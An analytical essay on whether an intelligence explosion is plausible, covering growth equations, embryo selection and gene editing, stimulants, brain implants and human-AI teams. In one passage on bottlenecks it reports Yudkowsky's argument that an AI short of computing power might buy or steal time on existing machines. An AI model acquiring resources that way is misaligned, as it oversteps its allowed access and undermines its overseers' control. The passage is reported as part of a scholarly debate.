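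Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the fizzle. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each further gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve. He called this argument incredibly oversimplified. It still suggests that our ancestors' brains were not close to a point where improvement becomes hopeless, and it supports biological enhancement at least as well as AI, since the improvements were biological. But selection produced those improvements over a very long time, so the argument is weaker evidence that a mind could find further improvements to itself.

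He also repeated his point that people have never used their discoveries to build better brains, which bears more directly on the drugs and the chips. So brains stayed much the same while research productivity fell. The decline shows that the problems get harder, but not whether researchers whose brains were improving could keep up.

Bottlenecks are a further difficulty. Thorstad argues that one step that is hard to speed up can delay the entire cycle, and even a very intelligent designer has to wait for somebody to mine materials and build factories. Yudkowsky answered that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. An AI short of computing power could improve its own code, or buy or steal time on existing machines, before it needed a new factory. This could avoid the delay for a while, but perhaps not for long enough for the AI to reach superintelligence.

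### Ceilings, and speed without intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, because a player who knows the optimal strategy can't improve her play by thinking further. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but working it out would take far too much computing, so players can get closer to it without reaching it.

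Hutter applied the same idea to intelligence in general, which he defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and runs from 0 to 1. AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score. Taken at face value, the upper limit on this measure makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

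Changing the scale can make the limit disappear. In Hutter's example, a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily until it reaches 1. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity at the same moment, though the program plays the same moves. Hutter thought the bounded scale was more natural for chess, but he thought the real world was vastly richer than chess and doubted that people were anywhere near the top. Chalmers likewise said it would be extremely surprising if the "meanderings of evolution" had come close to exhausting what computation allows. A ceiling far above human intelligence would still allow everything Vinge predicted, so this objection works only if the ceiling is low.

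*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether such a scale exists. Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional, so that any two minds can be ranked, and neither discusses intelligence in much detail. If intelligence consists of several abilities, one mind might be better than another at some and worse at the rest. That would be a problem for levels such as AI+ and AI++, but less of a problem for Chalmers's fallback, which requires only one ability that improves itself and brings other useful abilities with it.

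Hutter also distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of uploaded people inside a computer. If the computer gets faster and everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world slows down. People outside see activity that becomes too fast to follow and may eventually look like random noise. Neither group sees anyone become more intelligent. If the extra computing power supports more inhabitants instead, each of them stays as limited as before. The society might invent things faster, but Hutter saw no clear positive correlation between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

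Hutter is right that faster computers don't automatically produce better minds. But a singularity in Vinge's sense depends on what outsiders can foresee, and a fast enough society could be impossible for them to predict even if its members were no more intelligent than we are. Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence is therefore a better objection to Chalmers's superintelligence than to the modest claim Vinge defended in 1998.

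Hutter was more sceptical about augmentation. He thought physical and biological limits would probably prevent drugs or genetic engineering from producing a singularity. The intelligence of a technologically extended brain might explode, but he expected all the growth to be in the artificial part, until the biological part was superfluous.

### Intelligence and skill at design

An intelligence explosion also requires more intelligent minds to be better at making minds. Chalmers's main evidence for this was his comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that the comparison switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

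Chalmers's argument requires only that design ability can be used to produce greater design ability, but Turing's machines designed nothing. Turing's work is also good evidence that he was far better at design than an average person, rather than only slightly better. Even if the example succeeded, it would describe only one moment, early in the history of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

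These criticisms refute the example but not the proportionality thesis, which concerns systems that can do design work themselves. Researchers can now test the thesis directly by measuring how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

### A growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let A stand for capability, with A = 1 at the start, and suppose that

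dA/dt = cA^p

The constant c is the initial growth rate, and p measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. When p = 1, growth is exponential. For any other p, the solution is

A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p))

If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but more slowly than exponentially. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(c(p − 1)). The table assumes that growth starts at 10 per cent a year.

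| p | Years to double | Years to grow a hundredfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 180 | Never |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 58 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 46 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 37 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |

Infinity is best read as the point where the model breaks down. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that researchers treat it this way in a recent model of this kind. The finite figures are more useful. With p at 0.9 there is no mathematical singularity, yet capability still grows a hundredfold within a lifetime. *rebooting the singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research in reply to critics including Thorstad, separates a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. In the table, the first doubling takes 7.2 years in one case and 6.7 in another, so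 it would be hard to tell early on which case we are in.

To see where p comes from, it helps to separate the researchers from the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, which one can write as

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

E is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort itself grows with capability, as A^γ, then

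p = 1 + γλ − β

Ideas can therefore get harder to find without preventing an explosion. Growth is faster than exponential whenever γλ is greater than β.

The semiconductor figures allow a rough estimate of β and p. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold. For the growth rate to stay constant, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, so λ is about five times β. If λ is 1, β is about 0.19. If the number and ability of human researchers stay fixed, γ is 0 and p is about 0.8. If machines did the research and their effort grew in proportion to chip power, γ would be 1 and p about 1.8.

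So the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with a runaway. Bostrom had effectively assumed p = 2, reasoning that chips improved exponentially under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but on these figures correcting the mistake only lowers p from 2 to 1.8. His stronger point is that intelligence doesn't rise in step with hardware. For p to exceed 1 here, a tenfold improvement in chips would have to raise research effort by at least 56 per cent. Under Vinge's logarithmic rule, the increase would eventually fall below that, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power.

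The figure of 1.8 deserves little weight, because transistor counts don't measure intelligence and past returns may not last now that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. For software, which can improve without new factories, an explosion requires the ratio λ/β to exceed 1 when γ is 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* stresses how hard this ratio is to estimate for frontier AI. One 90 per cent interval, which comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues and which the author confirmed in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so it includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

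Thorstad considers an explosion so implausible in advance that only extraordinary evidence could support it. The median AI researcher in a survey by Grace and colleagues was less dismissive, giving a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach human level.

### Adding computers and adding people

The two routes differ most in γ. As in Solomonoff's model, money can buy machine researchers far more readily than human ones, who must first be raised and trained. A more efficient program also lets its owner run more copies on the same computers.

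The discussion of *rebooting the singularity* includes a thought experiment in which a leading AI laboratory can duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. The paper's author argued that *n* copies of Ava should contribute about as much as *n* new engineers, or more, because each new hire is likely to be less able than Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people. This is a good reason to set λ or γ below 1 for large numbers of copies, but not to set either to zero.

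For people who rely on tools, γ depends on how much improved tools multiply the work of a fixed number of users. If people still do part of the work, that multiplication has a limit, so γ falls towards zero and p ends up below 1. Biological enhancement could raise γ by making each researcher better, and the equation allows p to exceed 1 that way. But the equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. If an enhanced child needs 25 years before she can improve the method, capability stays finite at every date, whatever p is.

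Human population once seemed to follow the explosive version of the equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with p = 2 to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and Thorstad cites United Nations projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Better technology had long allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more technology, but as families grew richer they chose to have fewer children. By contrast, a business that grows richer by running AI systems has a strong incentive to buy more computers.

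## How far and how fast biology could raise human intelligence

A population that has stopped growing could still do more research if its members became more intelligent. Parents can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but repeated selection in the laboratory and the editing of hundreds of genes are still proposals. How much these methods could raise intelligence depends on how well we can predict it from DNA.

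### Polygenic scores

Nobody has found a single gene for intelligence. Thousands of common variants, places where one person's DNA differs from another's, each have a very small effect. To find them, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check, variant by variant, whether carriers do slightly better or worse on average. A polygenic score adds up the effects for one person:

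S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and b is the variant's estimated effect.

A positive b means only that the variant and high test results tend to occur together. The cause may be another variant nearby on the same chromosome. The variant may also be more common in families that give their children other advantages. A correlation that arises this way wouldn't help a couple choose among embryos, since all of them would grow up in the same family. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, polygenic scores can predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, but cognitive traits also show the clearest signs of such family-level effects. Comparing siblings is a fairer test, because chance alone decides which of their parents' variants each inherits.

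### Choosing one embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Nobody changes any DNA. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = E(n) × r × s

E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and intelligence among siblings is r, and s is the standard deviation of intelligence among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population. Siblings have about half the variance, which makes s equal to 15/√2, or 10.6 points. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, so with a correlation of 0.3 the gain is

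1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6 ≈ 4.9 points

The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so a couple with 1,000 embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten. Turley (2021) notes that the gain is also limited because embryos with the same parents differ less in their scores than embryos from different couples.

A more accurate score, by contrast, raises the gain in direct proportion, and scores have become more accurate. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be only about 2.5 IQ points above average. The best peer-reviewed result among siblings since then comes from a company that sells its score. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and found a correlation of 0.355 with intelligence test results. The test had just 13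 questions and took a few minutes, so luck had a considerable effect on the results. Adjusting for this raises the correlation to 0.456. The adjusted figure is better for choosing embryos, because genes affect ability and not luck, but it assumes that a longer test would have measured the same ability.

A smaller sample of American children gave an adjusted correlation of 0.408. But the company kept its scoring method secret, and one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The journal's editor accepted it but acknowledged that nobody can independently verify how much the score predicts.

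Another company, Nucleus Genomics, announced a similar score in September 2026 without peer review. In a white paper described in Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertises a 14.3-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who skip the test get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from testing is half that gap. The company says the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance among siblings after adjustment, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other.

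| Score | Correlation among siblings | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.30 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Peer-reviewed score, raw test results | 0.355 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Peer-reviewed score, adjusted for luck | 0.456 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Nucleus's claim, adjusted for luck | 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Perfect score for common variants, if they explain a third of the variance | 0.57 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

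The last row follows *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis that put the upper limit for the best of ten at about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6. The peer-reviewed score is just below that limit before adjustment and above it afterwards, so part of the disagreement may be about whether to accept the adjustment.

These gains are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. With the adjusted correlation of 0.456, a child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have about a 70 per cent chance of being more intelligent than an unselected sibling. A week before Nucleus's announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the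 7-point gain is real, because selecting by score can raise the average and still often fail to identify the embryo that would become the most intelligent child.

The gains are also smaller for many families. Researchers developed the peer-reviewed score on people of European ancestry. In their American sample, it kept about 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the sample included only 136 East Asian American children. The gain from ten embryos would then fall from 7.4 points to 4.9 and 4.4 respectively.

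### Ten generations in a laboratory

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that once geneticists knew much more, selecting the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), this figure comes from a simulation of ten million couples and assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. Setting r × s to 7.5 in the formula implies a correlation of about 0.71. The best published score would deliver roughly two-thirds of the estimated 11.5 points. With the same 7.5-point standard deviation, selecting the best of 100 embryos would add 18.8 points, and the best of 1,000 would add 24.3. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

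They thought a further technology could change that. In iterated embryo selection, nobody waits for the embryos to grow up:

1. Technicians read the DNA of a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which mature within six months.
3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until large genetic changes have built up.

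In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave upper limits of 65 points for five rounds of choosing the best of ten and 130 points for ten rounds, and expected diminishing returns. With today's best score, ten rounds would add 74 points if each gained 7.4. The gains would almost certainly shrink, because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds, and the reshuffling of DNA in each generation separates the variants in the score from the nearby variants that actually affect intelligence. If each round added a tenth less than the one before, ten rounds would add about 48 points.

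The predictions would also have to hold far outside the range anyone has tested. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that a score for general intelligence predicted equally well along its whole range. People three standard deviations above the mean score were one to two standard deviations ahead in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. But choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score itself by about 1.1 standard deviations a round, so the embryos would be more than three standard deviations up after three rounds. By the tenth, they would carry a combination of variants nobody has ever had, and no child from an earlier round would have grown up to show whether the selection worked.

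Animal breeding suggests that selection can push a trait well beyond its original range. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 strain about 4.2. Modern meat chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems, a risk nobody should accept for a child.

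Shulman and Bostrom identified drawbacks specific to people. To avoid inbreeding, a programme would need many donors or have to use much of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. The children would also be less closely related to the people who raised them. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers have bred mice this way. The entry cites a median forecast of 2036 for the first such human birth, later revised to 2033, but both figures are several years old.

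### Editing many genes at once

Editing would let parents give a child variants that neither of them carries. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) compared it with embryo selection, which they thought would need tens of thousands of embryos per couple to shift a trait by one standard deviation. For IQ, the formula gives a similar number, about 18,000, with the raw correlation of 0.355. With the adjusted correlation it gives about 600, still far more than any couple could produce today.

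Researchers modelled the effects of changing up to ten genetic variants in an embryo. In the model, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The researchers expected that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become possible in about 30 years.

Visscher and colleagues modelled diseases and blood measurements, so their results do not transfer directly to intelligence. The largest effects came from rare protective variants that most people lack, and nobody has found comparable variants for intelligence. They estimate that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which is 0.15 IQ points. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least 100 changed copies, and a gain of 90 points at least 600. The real numbers would be higher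 because most variants have smaller effects.

They acknowledged that they had treated the variants in the model as true causes of disease, although geneticists have confirmed very few. If two of ten edits with equal expected effects hit the wrong variant, a trait such as blood pressure would change by a fifth less than expected. Editing tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. In the model, these errors substantially reduced fertility, survival and health when the chance of one was 20 per cent or more and they were harmful enough. Many variants affect several traits, and some protect against one disease while raising the risk of another. A hundred edits for intelligence would multiply these risks, including the risk of changing other mental traits that the parents presumably also care about.

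Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objected to the project itself under the heading "Eugenics in Nature", noting that scores of countries and an international treaty forbid making genetically modified children. The objection matters even if the modelling is right, because a method that most countries prohibit will not produce many researchers soon.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs and electrical stimulation would be much faster because they work on adults, but so far their effects in healthy people are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and his colleagues pooled trials of three stimulants in healthy adults who had slept normally. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12. These gains, which wear off with the drug, would be about 3 and 2 points on an IQ scale, though most of the tests measured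 attention or memory. The third stimulant, dextroamphetamine, showed no reliable benefit.

Small gains on simple tests may not help with harder work. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 volunteers the same three drugs, or a placebo, and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve picking the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but chose less valuable sets on average. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. If this holds more generally, stimulants would do the least for the people whose abilities matter most for reaching a superhuman level.

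The evidence for brain stimulation is no better. Passing a weak current through the scalp is cheap and fairly safe, but in 2015 Jared Horvath and his colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any kind of thinking they examined. Other researchers disputed their methods, and some studies have found benefits when people receive the current while they train. In a 2013 study by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, stimulating one area of the brain during training helped volunteers learn new number symbols faster but made their use of the symbols less automatic. Stimulating another area had the reverse effect.

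### What people can buy in 2026

Parents in the United States can legally choose embryos by predicted intelligence. Nucleus offers such predictions along with tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that a competitor, Herasight, screens for height, longevity and IQ. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening unproven and concluded that doctors should not yet use it in their clinics. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* reached a similar view after testing breast cancer scores in embryos. The scores usually made only a modest difference to the choice of embryo, and nobody knows whether using them would affect a child's later health.

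British clinics may test embryos only for conditions on the regulator's list, which does not include low intelligence. Britain also forbids heritable gene editing, and since 2015 the US Congress has used budget laws to keep the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it. In China, He Jiankui went to prison after announcing in 2018 that two gene-edited babies had been born.

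Public opinion may also delay the stronger methods. In surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection*, 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observed that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, then rose sharply.

### The calendar

Even with a perfect method, the child would have to grow up before doing research. The table allows a year for IVF and pregnancy and assumes that the child starts research at 25, which is early. For iterated selection, it uses the older forecast that the method will be ready in 2036 and adds ten rounds of six months each. For editing, it adds 30 years to the date of Visscher and colleagues' estimate.

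| Method | Ready | Time in the laboratory | Birth | Start of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one embryo | 2026 | None | 2027 | 2052 |
| Ten rounds of iterated selection | 2036 | 5 years | 2042 | 2067 |
| Editing hundreds of variants | 2055 | None | 2056 | 2081 |

The dates for iterated selection and editing are optimistic, because responsible researchers would want to see some enhanced children grow up before making many more. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would be about three years old in 2030, the last year of Vinge's forecast.

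Runaway growth in intelligence also requires each enhanced generation to improve the method for the next. At 26 years per cycle, ten cycles take 260 years, without counting time for research. If each generation needs ten years to find an improvement, the total is 360 years. Iterated selection fits ten genetic generations into five years, but it does not shorten this timeline, because all ten use the score that existed at the start and no enhanced person can contribute until they have grown up.

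Choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would add at most 74 IQ points over ten generations, or 260 years, if both parents always came from selected embryos and the gain per generation never shrank. The Flynn effect would add about as much in that time if it continued, which is doubtful.

Pearce hoped to avoid the wait by editing adults' genes. No method exists for raising intelligence this way, and many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult would be too late.

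### Very intelligent people and strong superhumanity

IQ is a ranking. A score of 145 means that about one person in 740 scores that high, and 190 would mean one in a billion. Beyond that, there is almost nobody to compare with, so "an IQ of 250" has no clear meaning. A 10 per cent higher IQ also does not mean 10 per cent more intelligence, so one cannot use IQ points to measure the steps in Chalmers's chain of improvements.

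By this ranking, a gain of 7 points would leave nearly all children well inside the ordinary range. The 48 points from ten rounds of iterated selection would give children of average parents a mean of 148, still below many living people. A mean of 190 would take a gain of 90 points, but if each round adds a tenth less than the last, the total gain can never exceed 74, so children of average parents could not reach it. Donors whose children would average 130 without selection could reach a mean of 190 in 16 rounds, if the scores still worked so far beyond anyone tested.

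Even an IQ of 190 might not count as strong superhumanity, which means a difference in kind from human intelligence. People with extraordinary minds, such as von Neumann, have changed several sciences without making the future unforeseeable. *Charting the cognitive development of children* found no sign that people at the extremes of the score differ in kind from others. This does not rule out a threshold further on, like the one between apes and people. But our ancestors crossed that threshold through natural selection acting on new mutations as they arose, while embryo selection only recombines variants that people already carry.

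Enhancement could matter more through the number of exceptional people. A small shift in the average has a large effect far from the average, as the expected numbers per million children show:

| Average IQ of the group | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,350 | 32 |
| 107 | 5,650 | 205 |
| 115 | 22,750 | 1,350 |

These figures assume that IQ follows a normal distribution even at the extremes, where the evidence is poor. The additional people would probably be useful, because ability still matters near the top. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, cites research by Robertson and colleagues finding that differences in quantitative ability predict later careers even among students in the top 1 per cent. But research also depends on things other than ability, and many people with very high scores choose other work.

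If every child came from the best of ten embryos, the number of people with IQs above 145 would roughly quadruple once those children had grown up. Research effort on computer chips had to double about every ten years. If that effort rose in proportion to the number of such people, the quadrupling would cover about 20 years of the required growth, less than the time it takes to raise the next generation.

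## What brain interfaces and AI assistants add to human ability

Implants and software work on adults, so nobody has to wait for an enhanced child to grow up and start doing research. Most of the projects that Vinge proposed for intelligence amplification relied on one or the other, and people now use both. Some paralysed people talk and work using electrodes implanted in their brains, and most programmers use AI every day.

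### What implants have achieved

In 1993 Vinge wrote that a brain link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. The best implants now do far more for patients than a menu could, at much less than 100 bits per second. They record from the part of the brain that controls the muscles of the face and throat. When the patient tries to speak, a computer matches the neurons' activity to speech sounds and works out the most likely words.

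*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Over nearly two years, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, or about 580 hours of talking. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system, which had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got more than 99 per cent of them right. He rated 92 per cent of the sentences in his own conversations as at least mostly correct, which is probably the better guide to daily use.

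Two earlier speech implants, each tested in one person, were slightly faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports speeds of 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size, and 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Another person with ALS used a brain implant at home for about seven years without a major technical failure, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*.

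Typing by implant is slower. One system that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute. Justin Jude and his colleagues later had paralysed people type on an ordinary keyboard layout by attempting finger movements, and the faster reached about 22 words a minute. The company Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on squares in a grid, though its engineers did better with a mouse.

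Converting words into bits makes these results comparable with Vinge's figure. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, and an average word has about five characters.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
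| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Healthy person typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Implant, speech at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, speech with a large vocabulary | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant, speech with a small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |

The implant that allowed a man to keep his job therefore transmits data at about a twentieth of the rate Vinge had in mind. He was right that a slow link would be valuable, and if anything overestimated how fast it had to be.

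### Ten bits per second

The last two rows of the table suggest that healthy people are not much faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and concludes that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. This rate counts only differences that affect the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard they press it.

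Slow fingers do not seem to be the explanation. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, and one record holder took them in during about 5.5 seconds:

65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

Solving the cube took roughly as long as studying it, but it should have taken much longer if the hands were the bottleneck. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is only rough.

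The senses take in far more information than people can act on. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits per second. Vinge expected a link through the optic trunk to carry about a million, which is a hundredth of that capacity but still 100,000 times what anyone could act on. Elon Musk said he founded Neuralink because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predicted that his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and said he could just use a telephone.

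These numbers measure different things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals an interface can physically record, the brain states a computer can recognise in them, and the information a person can actually use or express. Vinge's million bits belong to the first category and Zheng and Meister's 10 to the last. Adding electrodes directly increases the signals recorded, but it increases what the person can use or express only until the person becomes the slowest part of the system. For example, a decoder might pick up a word that the patient is reading silently or has decided not to say, so somebody has to take the time to confirm that she meant it.

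Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from people who perceive and act through their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. He considers this an open question but doubts that such a stream runs at anything like a thousand times the usual speed, because the brain evolved to control a body, and brain rhythms have hardly changed as mammal brains grew several thousandfold.

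A low rate of communication also does not imply low intelligence. A mathematician can think for a year and then write down a proof in an afternoon, so her average output will be far below one bit per second. The limit of 10 bits per second matters to intelligence amplification because it applies to the traffic between a person and a computer. An implant that only carries messages is a somewhat faster screen and keyboard. To make its owner qualitatively more intelligent, it would have to contribute to her thinking, and the brain would need a new pathway for that.

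### Restoring a function and exceeding one

Vinge thought that giving the brain a new fast link would be far harder than using a pathway it already has. Nearly all the successes so far use an existing pathway. Speech implants work because the patient's brain still produces the commands it used to send to the mouth, so the computer has specific signals to detect. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviewed 15 studies of implants that record from inside the cortex. The studies covered 29 cases of ALS, brainstem stroke or spinal cord injury, and none of the patients had functional movement in their arms and legs.

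At 56 words a minute, the speech implants are faster than a healthy person typing on a smartphone. But a healthy person who wants to write faster can dictate at conversational speed, which no implant has matched, so a surgeon would have no good reason to operate.

Implants that send signals *into* the brain have a weaker record. Zheng and Meister noted that, after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. The field has since improved. In 2025, Frank Holz and his colleagues reported that most patients in a trial of a wireless chip under the retina could use it to read letters or words at home. These patients had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, and the chip restored part of it through surviving cells.

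The clearest case of an added ability comes from rats. In 2013 Eric Thomson and his colleagues fitted adult rats with an infrared detector that stimulated the part of the brain that handles touch from the whiskers. Within weeks the rats learned to find infrared lights they could not see, and they could still use their whiskers. Vinge had suggested putting electrodes into animal embryos because he thought a brain would have to grow around a new connection. An adult brain can evidently adapt to a simple signal. However, the detector gave the rats a new sense without making them better at reasoning.

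The closest example of enhancement in people is a memory experiment. In 2018 Robert Hampson and his colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They then stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's own successful recall, and memory scores rose by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so this may be another case of restoring a function. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person outperform the best humans on any mental task.

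Skills look even harder to add. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscle control, hearing and past training, which all differ from the first pianist's. Stimulation might help someone learn the piano faster, but it could not copy the ability into their brain.

### Chess teams

People can work with AI through a screen, without surgery, and chess provides the longest record of how human-computer teams compare with the machine alone. When Vinge proposed letting such teams enter tournaments, programs could already beat almost everyone except the best players. Garry Kasparov tried the idea in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a program, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had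 beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Teams of strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a powerful machine built for chess. But the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. They had learned which program to trust in each kind of position and where to make it look further. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines had mattered more than skill at chess.

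The human advantage has since become hard to find. The best chess programs are now rated hundreds of points above the world champion, so a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program, and almost every top-level game is a draw. This may be partly because perfect play leads to a draw, which would leave humans little room to show an advantage. Even so, if human guidance still added much, the best players should win more often than they do. The period in which a human-machine team could clearly beat both the best human and the best machine probably lasted less than 20 years.

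### When a person makes the machine worse

Researchers have since tested such teams in many other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination improved on the better of the two when that was the human, but did worse when it was the AI.

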